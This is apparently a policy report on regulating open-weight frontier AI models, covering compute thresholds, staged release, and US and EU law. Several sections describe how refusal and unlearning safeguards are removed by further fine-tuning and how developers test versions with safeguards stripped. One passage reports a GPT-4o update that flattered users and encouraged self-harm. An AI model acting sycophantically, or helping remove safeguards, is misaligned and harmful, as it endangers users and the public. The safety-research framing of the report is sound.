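The figures for later years are less reliable, because some methods help large training runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might make a run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. A small developer may therefore not get the full gains measured at a leading company. But the open developers closest to the frontier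 train at around 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, where Davidson's example still gives a large benefit.

These gains build up during the lag between closed and open models. If an open developer matches a closed model trained with 10^26 FLOP six to ten months later, a sixfold yearly gain means it needs roughly 2 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the European threshold but under the American one. Distillation can lower the amount further, since the student's total does not include the compute another company used to train the teacher.

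### Anthropic's disclosure

Closed models can also fall below the American threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high, though he still considered compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

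Four days earlier, David Sacks, who had advised President Trump on AI, had attacked a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported his argument that this was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, so it would burden smaller developers and help their better-funded rivals. If Kaplan is right, most of Anthropic's 2026 models exceeded the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten, and a threshold of 10^27 FLOP would have missed nearly all of them. Sacks's worry about small companies may still be fair, since a training run of 10^25 FLOP no longer takes a very large budget.

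*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called Kaplan's statement "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that depend on measuring compute. One proposal, Plan A, would have developers publish their algorithmic advances, and it assumes that governments could monitor every cluster large enough to use those advances dangerously. If near-frontier training needs less compute than the plan's designers thought, more unmonitored clusters are large enough to do so. According to the post, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish had clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning, so they do not leave out a large part of the training.

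Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. In his hypothetical, Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and new methods have since made training three times as efficient, so a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. These numbers are guesses, but the argument is sound. The most dangerous abilities may appear only in the largest models, which a threshold could still cover.

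The threshold might not cover these developers for long, though. If the compute needed to match a given model falls sixfold a year, it drops from 3 × 10^26 to 10^26 in about seven months, which is close to the recent lag of open models. By the time an open developer could match Fable 5, it might need slightly less compute than the threshold in California's law.

Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer by training at least one model above the compute threshold. Anthropic is therefore probably covered because of its largest models, even if many of its others fall below the threshold. An open-weight developer that later reaches the same level of capability with better methods may never train a model above it.

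### Reasoning training and longer thinking

Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between compute and ability. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law firm Orrick's guide to SB 53, explains that the threshold counts compute from the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to a model. But an operation of reinforcement learning can improve some abilities far more than an operation of pre-training. R1's extra training took about 5% as much chip time as V3's training, yet it doubled the score on the AIME mathematics contest.

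Data from the leading American companies show something similar. They measure a model's progress in pre-training by its loss, which tells how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

loss = −average of log p(correct next token)

A lower loss means better predictions. Companies often convert the loss to perplexity, which is e^loss. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens.

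Kaplan compared several models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a better loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that GPT-4o had about the same loss as o3 but scored only 127, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. The companies measure loss on different text, and the index scores came from tests with different settings, so small differences may mean little, but the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is harder to dismiss.

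Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch notes that the speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and greater investment in reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove that reinforcement learning was the cause, since developers were improving other things too.

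Models can also improve with no further training. A reasoning model often does better if it reasons for longer, and a user can ask for many answers and take the most common one. DeepSeek raised R1-Zero's AIME accuracy from 77.9% to 86.7% with the second method. A training-compute threshold does not count the compute used to produce these answers. Counting it would make little difference, because generating a token takes only about 2 FLOP per active parameter. A 20,000-token answer from R1 takes about 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP, so even a million such answers would add less than a thousandth to the compute used to train it.

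This makes a threshold less useful for open-weight models in particular. A company that serves a closed model can limit how long customers run it, or charge them more for longer runs. People with their own copy can use as much computing power as they can afford. They can also train the model further, past a threshold, and a regulator could not act until it discovered who had done it.

Loss could replace compute as the measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. A limit on loss would not become outdated as pre-training algorithms improved, because better algorithms lead to a lower loss. Developers can also forecast a model's loss before they train it.

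But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Kaplan warned that limiting only pre-training would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks for alignment. To measure loss, outsiders would also need access to the model's probabilities and an agreed set of text the model had not seen. They could do this with a published base model, but open developers often release only the fine-tuned version, whose loss is a poor guide to how well the original predicted text.

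### How many models would a threshold cover?

More efficient training lets capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold, but growing training budgets also put more models above it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses Epoch AI's database of notable models to estimate how quickly the number above the threshold will grow.

They began with the total compute available for AI. One estimate put its growth at 3.4-fold a year, and data on past training runs suggested 6.3-fold. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, for an average of about 4.1-fold. They then assumed companies would use 40% of this compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest typically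 accounted for about 90% of training compute. Running the calculation 1,000 times with varied assumptions gave the following median counts of models released by the end of each year.

| Threshold | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 90% range for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10^25 FLOP | 23 | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Over 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Over 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 | 9–56 |

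Each year adds more models than the one before. Kumar and Manning also looked at relative thresholds, which move with the largest model trained so far. A threshold that covers models within a factor of ten of the largest model's training compute would include a median of about 15 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Within a factor of about 3, the median is about 7, and within a factor of about 32, it is 21 or 22. These medians stay nearly constant from year to year, so an agency could plan its staffing around them, although the uncertainty for any single year is wide. For the factor of ten, the 90% range for 2028 is 7 to 35 models.

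The forecast's medians are probably too low, especially far from the frontier, because the database leaves out many smaller models. On the other hand, the counts include Chinese models that their developers might never offer in Europe or the United States. Kumar and Manning checked their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within its 90% range. That is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because they based the method partly on data from those years and some of the ranges were wide.

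Kaplan's disclosure also casts doubt on the median forecast of 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026. If most of Anthropic's releases are below that line, the true number could be lower. One company isn't enough to refute the forecast, and Anthropic may be unusually efficient. But Epoch's estimates could also be wrong for other closed models, since few of their developers publish their training compute.

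A relative threshold would have been better than a fixed one at identifying DeepSeek, but only if regulators had set it low enough. Kumar and Manning took GPT-4o as the largest model of 2024, at an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly 12 times the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, so a threshold at one-tenth of GPT-4o's compute would have narrowly missed V3, while one at 1/32 would have covered it.

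Applying a relative threshold also requires knowing the size of the largest run, which its developer may keep secret. If the largest run in early 2026 was 10^27 FLOP, a threshold 32 times lower would cover V4-Pro only if it was trained on more than about 108 trillion tokens. If the largest run was instead Fable 5, at Nesov's hypothetical 3 × 10^26 FLOP, 32 trillion tokens would be enough. As with any relative definition, a model can also drop out of coverage without becoming any less dangerous.

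### Thresholds as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds have a good reply to much of this, because most of them never claimed that compute measures danger. Kumar and Manning cite Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's argument that a threshold works as an initial filter to identify general-purpose models that deserve a closer look. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer has some extra paperwork and a regulator spends some time reviewing it. Stricter rules can then depend on a more careful assessment.

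This is a convincing defense against the complaint that thresholds cover too many models, provided that the first-stage duties are light, because the second stage can correct false alarms. It is less convincing for models below the threshold, since the second stage can't catch models the filter missed if nobody examines them. The European Commission can partly remedy this by designating a model with lower compute as posing systemic risk, but only if officials have some other way of noticing it.

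R1 is a somewhat ambiguous example of such an omission, because it was close to the frontier but nobody had shown that it could seriously endanger the public. Leaving it out in 2025 was clearly wrong if the filter was meant to identify the leading developers, but may have been right if it was meant to find dangerous models. Leaving out the open models of 2026 would be harder to justify, because the British and American institutes judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks without human help.

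A lower threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have covered V3 and R1. But by the end of 2023, Kumar and Manning's data already contained 19 notable models above that level, and 54 above 10^23. Those numbers must be much higher now. Sacks's objection about the burden on small developers would be much stronger at 10^24 than at the threshold he criticized.

Capability tests measure risk more directly than training compute does. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, describes a test for biological weapons in which novices simulate the key steps, some with access to a model and some without. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helped. Some developers also decide in advance which abilities they would not tolerate in a model without strong safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training create and use biological weapons. The US executive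 order of June 2, 2026 similarly defines a covered frontier model by its cyber capability on classified tests.

These tests do worse on California's practical criteria. A developer can't know the result for certain before training a model, and trials with human participants are slow and expensive. Testers can also underestimate a model if they give it poor tools or too little time. A government that can't afford to test every model also needs a way to choose which ones to test. The two approaches therefore work best together, with the government using compute or another cheap measure to choose which models to test, and then using the test results to decide what to do next.

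California has until January 1, 2027 to say whether its own threshold needs changing. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives that deadline for the first annual recommendations on how to define a frontier model and its developer. Separate proposals announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would require independent testing through all stages of training, development and deployment, and set baseline standards for all AI companies.

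Regulators can already find capable open-weight models easily without using compute, because the developers want people to notice them. AISI and CAISI did not need a compute figure to decide that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were worth testing. A regulator could test any open model that scores highly on a public index, or any new model from a company whose previous model did. The main drawback would be less warning. A developer knows its compute months before release, but a public score may appear only days before the weights, or on the same day, and by then it may be too late for a regulator to ask for changes.

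## What can a rule ask of a developer whose weights are public?

Governments and companies mostly designed frontier safety rules for closed models, which stay under the developer's control. A developer cannot undo an open release, and people who have the weights can remove the model's safeguards. A rule for open-weight developers therefore has to focus mainly on what they do before release.

### Which duties survive release?

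Frontier safety rules and company policies typically include seven duties, and open release affects them differently.

| Duty | With a closed model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The developer tests the product that customers will use | The tests also have to cover versions that other people could make |
| Staged access | The developer can widen or narrow access at any time | Possible only until publication |
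| Monitoring of use | The developer can see requests and close accounts | Possible only on the developer's own service |
| Incident response | The developer can check its records and block the cause | The developer can warn people, but can't see or stop most use |
| Updates | The developer changes the model for everyone | Users decide whether to install the new version |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | Impossible |
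| Security of weights | Needed for as long as theft would be dangerous | Needed only until publication |

The most serious loss is the ability to withdraw a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month. If OpenAI had found a similar fault in that model, it could have published a better version, but everyone with the old one could have kept using it.

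Updates to an open model still help prevent accidents. A hospital or bank has good reason to install a corrected version, although it may have to redo any customization it made to the old one. But a criminal who benefits from the fault has no reason to install the update.

A regulator can still require a developer to monitor its own service. Moonshot and DeepSeek, for example, can watch for misuse on theirs and close accounts. But anyone who expects to be caught can run a copy of the model elsewhere, so monitoring mostly catches people who are careless or lack the hardware to run their own copy.

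Incident response is harder for the same reason, since a developer usually has no record of what happened on somebody else's computer. Researchers are working on ways to identify a model after people have changed it. Some put a hidden mark in the weights, and others compare the weights of two models to infer whether one descends from the other. These methods could help an investigator identify the model an attacker used. Casper and colleagues warned that it is still hard to make a mark that is difficult both to notice and to remove.

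*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) points out that a duty to protect weights from theft has no purpose after they are published. The duty matters a lot before then, because a thief could end a careful staged release on the first day. De Gregorio also argues that developers can't prevent other people from modifying a published model. A law that required them to would in effect ban open release. If lawmakers want to ban the open release of some models, they should say so and define which ones.

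### Testing what a model could become

The developer of a closed model can test it with its safeguards in place, because customers will use it that way. With an open-weight model, it is more useful to test how dangerous the model could become after someone adapts it for harm.

OpenAI ran such a test before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether someone seeking to misuse the larger model could train it to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

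Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) carried out the test at OpenAI in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend a million dollars or more on computing but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They made a version that almost never refused harmful requests, then used OpenAI's best internal training methods to try to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They did not publish the adapted models.

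OpenAI compared the results with those of o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below High. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the adapted gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one test and below it on the other three. The adapted model did well on written questions but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four more tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than an updated DeepSeek R1 that could search the web.

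The extra training barely helped with hacking. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 practice challenges, but neither it nor o3 solved any of five simulated networks without hints. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set written for professionals. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or stopping too soon. Newer models have improved at long practical tasks, where these weaknesses are common, so the result is a poor guide to the open models of 2026. By July 2026, Kimi K3 could finish a simulated network attack once in ten attempts.

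OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the adapted model did not reach High in either field, and OpenAI released the weights. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they might have underestimated the worst case, because their training sets were small and their tools simple. They also compared their adapted model with competitors' models that they had not adapted in the same way, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it probably was.

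The comparison with o3 is less reassuring because o3 was itself near the limit. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, noted that o3 was close to High and had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. METR reviewed OpenAI's methods and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI said it adopted nine. The review was narrow, since OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days and did not ask METR whether to release the model. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's published account.

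METR also asked how OpenAI decides that a model has reached High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but didn't share them. METR could therefore check how OpenAI had tested the model, but not what result would have stopped the release. A rule that requires this kind of test should also require the developer to tell somebody outside the company what counts as failing before the test begins.

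Few developers report such tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published one before release. Thinking Machines, an American startup led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has since reported a similar test. It released its first model, Inkling, on July 15, 2026, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes training versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests. The company found that these versions gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open models already give. Four outside organizations also tested the models before release. So a startup can do this kind of testing, but it is probably too expensive to require of everyone who publishes a model.

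These tests are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary committee that current tests can't show that a system is safe. It also cites Anthropic's admission that it may soon be unable to clearly rule out the next level of dangerous capability. A closed developer can add a safeguard when it discovers a danger it missed, but an open developer can't. This is a good reason to set stricter limits for open models and leave a larger margin for error.

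### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Developers would have more room for error if they could build safeguards that survive further training. Most current safeguards come from training the finished model to refuse some requests or to "unlearn" some knowledge. Casper and colleagues found that even the best methods of this kind often fail within dozens of steps of further training. Researchers who develop tougher versions often report that these safeguards withstand further training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers tested them, the best lasted only several hundred training steps.

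Removing dangerous material before pre-training works better than training a model to withhold it, because a model that withholds knowledge still has it, while a model that never saw the material would have to learn it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained on text from which researchers had removed material related to biological threats. On fill-in-the-blank questions about that material, the models did no better than chance, and their general knowledge hardly suffered. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training the model, although it also removed many harmless documents.

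*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls safeguarding open-weight models an unsolved problem, but rates strict filtering as the most durable method so far. It cites a finding that undoing the filtering of a language model can take up to 10,000 training steps, or 305 million tokens. That is far more than other safeguards take to undo, but only about 0.002% of the text DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. Casper and colleagues noted that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They were unsure how much harder it would be for a misuser to get suitable training data. Filtering could therefore stop people with little skill, but a determined and competent group could probably get past it.

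OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. The company filtered out hazardous biological material and roughly halved the text from several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues expected the model to do worse in biology than o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had not been halved. Instead, gpt-oss did about as well. One explanation is that half the text is still plenty to learn from, so the result may not apply to stricter filtering.

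Casper and colleagues concluded that filtering training data works best when developers remove a whole scientific field, and poorly for general tendencies such as toxic language. They left open whether it can limit hacking, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Moonshot said that it cut data about hacking from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but there is little evidence yet on how much such cuts achieve or how long the effects last. A capable model can also make up for some of the knowledge it lacks by using dangerous information that somebody gives it or that it finds on the web.

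The results are more promising for specialized biological models, which developers usually publish openly. The 2026 study of protein models found that filtering out viral proteins made models worse at tasks involving viruses, especially larger models. If language models behaved the same way, filtering would become more useful as they grew, but nobody has shown that they do.

A regulator could reasonably require developers to filter material on well-defined biological and chemical dangers out of their training data and to report how they did it. The evidence doesn't support letting a developer publish an otherwise dangerous model just because it filtered the data.

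### Releasing in stages

A developer can also delay publishing the weights and widen access gradually. Thinking Machines proposes starting with a small group that uses the model on the company's servers, then opening monitored access to the public, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. Before that last step, customers could train their own versions on the company's servers. This would give them much of the benefit of open weights, while the company could still monitor them and cut off access. Thinking Machines has not decided what evidence it should require before moving a model from one stage to the next.

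Z.ai carried out a short staged release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security companies got access first, in controlled settings. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find such flaws, and it reported that the model scored higher than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of this skill. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, said that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying weights before, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

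Z.ai then published the weights under a license that allows almost any use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using the models most capable of hacking. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control GLM-5.3 after publication.

Two weeks is enough time to run tests and warn the maintainers of important software, but many organizations take much longer to install fixes. The UK AI Security Institute describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. GLM-5.3 trailed closed models in hacking by six or seven months, so another two weeks added little. The delay would have been more valuable if the tests could have led Z.ai to withhold the weights, but Z.ai had already said when it would publish them. A rule that requires staged release should therefore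 set a minimum waiting period and also let bad test results stop the release.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, proposed tiers of access that could be permanent. They wrote the report for a Brussels think tank in July 2025 and republished it in February 2026. Most models would remain freely available. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but was valuable to science, only verified researchers could download it, much as medical databases such as the UK Biobank approve their users. Others could run experiments on the model in a "sandbox" without getting the weights. Özcan and colleagues accepted that some future models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

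They chose controlled access partly because they had little faith in licenses. Meta's license prohibited military use of Llama, but Chinese researchers allegedly used it that way anyway. Verified downloads have a similar weakness, since one approved person can leak the weights to everyone, as happened with the first LLaMA within a week of its release in 2023. For a model that would be dangerous in public, a sandbox is considerably safer than a download for trusted researchers, although it is less useful to them.

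### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a guide for developers of open-weight models near the frontier. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, started from an existing Chinese framework for frontier AI. They looked for steps that assume the developer keeps control after release, and adapted them for developers that don't. The result has six stages:

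1. Risk identification describes how open release could lead to misuse and accidents. Tse and colleagues left out the risk of losing control of an AI system, because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.
2. Risk thresholds set the limits beyond which a risk is unacceptable.
3. Risk analysis tests the model against those limits, including versions that a well-equipped misuser could make.
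4. Risk evaluation puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone. A developer can publish a green model, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one.
5. Risk mitigation reduces the danger, mainly through measures that work before release, such as filtering training data.
6. Risk governance divides responsibility among the developer, the companies that adapt or host the model, and others.

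Developers are supposed to consider four dimensions when they set the thresholds. One is the deployment environment, meaning where and under what oversight people will use the model, which for open weights could be almost anywhere. Another is the threat source, meaning whoever or whatever might cause harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced groups, but point out that the distinction partly disappears after release, because a professional team can remove the safeguards and share the result with ordinary users, who then need no special skill. METR had noted that OpenAI's gpt-oss review left out a similar case, in which a biology company retrains the model for its own purposes and publishes the new weights.

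The third dimension, enabling capability, is what the model makes possible. For open weights, this means the most that anyone could get the model to do after further training. The fourth, societal resilience, is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together create more risk than society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous to publish one year might therefore be acceptable a few years later if defenses have improved.

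This approach is sensible and gives good reasons for setting stricter limits on open models, but Tse and colleagues don't say how much stricter. They give no scale for any of the four dimensions and no formula for combining them, and recommend "holistic judgment" instead. They adopt the older framework's descriptions of unacceptable outcomes without converting them into test scores for open models. They also refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", although anyone in the world can download published weights. It isn't clear whether a developer should consider the best-defended country, the worst-defended one or something in between.

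The framework recommends staged release for yellow models and uses GLM-5.3 as an example. It gives no numerical thresholds, so an outsider cannot check whether GLM-5.3 should have been red. Z.ai helped write the framework and earns money from open models, so this discretion is convenient for it. But OpenAI kept its thresholds private too, and any number chosen now would rest on weak evidence. A developer could at least publish the number it used and explain the choice, so that others could object before the weights were released.

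*Beyond the Binary* doesn't give numbers either, but it suggests that government AI safety institutes should lead in setting thresholds. It also requires more proof from the developer. Özcan and colleagues would allow open release only with credible evidence that the risks are manageable. Tse and colleagues ask developers to weigh the added risk against the added benefit, and accept that developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. The first approach favors withholding the weights when a developer is unsure about the danger, while the second may allow release if the expected benefits are large enough.

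### Does it matter what others have already released?

Many supporters of open models think developers should ask how much risk a release adds. Tse and colleagues take this idea of marginal risk from a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and others. If a criminal can already download an equally capable model, or find the same help with a search engine, keeping a new model private prevents very little harm. It also stops researchers from examining the weights and companies from running the model on private data, and it leaves defenders with fewer tools.

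Both companies gave weight to marginal risk when they decided to publish. OpenAI found that another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most biology tests. Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk, partly because people could already download models at least as capable in the dangerous fields. These are good arguments if the comparisons are right, because a model that gives misusers no new abilities should not face the same restrictions as one that does.

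The risk an open model adds depends on what a misuser could use instead, though. An open model that is only as capable as a closed one may still add considerable risk, because the closed model has filters and its developer can ban people. The closed model gives a misuser similar help only if its safeguards are easy to get around. Zhang notes that evaluators also struggle to agree on a baseline, so two developers can reach different estimates of the risk added by similar models.

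Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose a rule allows any release that scores no more than four points above the best existing open model on a test of dangerous knowledge. Five releases in a row could raise the highest open-model score by 20 points, even if every developer correctly reported that it had added only a little. Wallace and colleagues warned about this in their own assessment of gpt-oss, and recommended that developers consider the absolute risk as well as the added risk.

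Tse and colleagues also recommend periodically reviewing the cumulative trend. But they suggest lighter checks for open models well below the closed frontier, which partly works against those reviews. As closed models improve, open models would come to qualify for lighter checks without being any less dangerous. A fixed limit on dangerous capability avoids this problem. A regulator could also compare each release with the open models available on a fixed date, so that the baseline didn't rise with every new model.

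Marginal risk is still a reasonable guide for a single developer, which can't undo what its competitors have published. A regulator can consider all releases together, but only if its rules reach most developers. *Beyond the Binary* gives an example from 2025, when Anthropic applied extra caution to Claude Opus 4 because it might help people make weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't measure the danger that worried Anthropic, so R1 may have been less dangerous. If it was as dangerous, a strict limit that applied only to Anthropic would have done little to keep that ability away from the public.

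## How have American and European rules treated open-weight and Chinese models?

A law may have no effect on the developer of an open-weight model if the law's definitions exclude the model or if the government can't make the developer comply. Compliance is hard to enforce when the company is in China and gives its model away.

### California's dispute over derivatives

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have had to test for "critical harms" and take reasonable care to prevent them. These harms included mass deaths and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million of damage.

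An early version also covered models likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. That test would have accounted for better algorithms, so an efficient open-weight model could eventually have met it with much less compute. Critics found the test vague, and lawmakers removed it before the final vote.

The argument over open models was mostly about derivatives, the bill's term for copies and modified versions of a covered model. The bill required developers to consider the harm that derivatives could do, as well as harm from the original model. Supporters thought this was necessary because fine-tuning can remove safeguards. Opponents, including Meta and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, thought it would make developers responsible for other people's changes and discourage them from publishing weights. They also objected to a requirement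 that developers be able to shut a model down.

Wiener accepted several amendments that, among other changes, limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, would become responsible for the result as a new model. A model fine-tuned with less than that would remain a derivative of the original.

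That bar was about 170 times the compute DeepSeek used to train R1 from V3, which was roughly 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP if its chips ran as fast as they had for V3. Someone could therefore have greatly changed a covered model's abilities while the company that published it remained responsible. The opponents had a point about this, although the bill required only reasonable care and excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere.

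The bill would have covered no open-weight model of the time. Even Llama 3.1 405B, released a month before the vote, was well below the compute threshold. The bill mattered most to Meta, which had its headquarters in California and seemed likely to cross the threshold with its next open model. Foreign developers were not exempt, and operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model. But California could have enforced this requirement only against operators within its jurisdiction.

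Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He argued that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. DeepSeek's R1, released less than four months later, supported his doubts about using size to identify the leading models, since it was far below the bill's threshold.

### The laws in California and New York

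Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law with the same compute figure. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. A large developer must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

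SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. It defines deploying a model as making it available for others to use, copy or modify, which includes publishing the weights.

Even so, most Chinese developers probably fall outside at least one part of the law. The open models whose training compute outsiders can estimate are below the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek and Moonshot are also much smaller businesses than the leading American companies. Alibaba is the main exception, because its revenue is over $100 billion a year and it has American subsidiaries. If it trained a model above the compute threshold, it would have all the duties of a large developer.

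The revenue test spares startups some paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of how widely an open-weight model is used, because a company can earn almost nothing from a model that millions of people download.

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, originally covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, even if the total was far below 10^26 FLOP. This might have covered Chinese models trained on American ones, but the act's duties applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a company that had cheaply distilled one model would have been exempt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of SB 53, with the same revenue figure. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

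Neither state's law is limited to developers with an office there. To enforce it, though, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that it has jurisdiction over the company. That is easier if the company sells access to people in the state than if it has only posted weights online for anyone to download. The state would then have to collect the penalty from a company that might have no American assets. Both laws also place their duties on the developer, so they give the state little power over American companies that host or use the developer's model.

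### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, making a model available for download counts as offering it. A Chinese developer therefore has legal duties in the EU as soon as people there can download its model's weights.

The Act exempts many open models from some of those duties. A model qualifies if its license lets anyone use, change and share it, and if its developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

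| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Policy for respecting copyright | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Technical documents for regulators | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the developer is foreign | No | Yes |
| Risk assessment, incident reports and security | No | Yes |

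On compute alone, R1 falls in the middle column and the weaker Llama 3.1 405B falls in the last. The Commission can move a model to the last column if it judges the model to be as capable or as influential as those above the threshold. The Act gave developers until August 2027 to bring models already on the market in August 2025, including these two, into compliance.

The guidelines also deny the exemption to models whose licenses ban commercial use or require very large users to get separate permission. Llama's license had such a limit. Some Chinese developers have recently added similar terms, according to the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026). If they keep adding them to earn more from big customers, they will lose the exemption in Europe even for smaller models.

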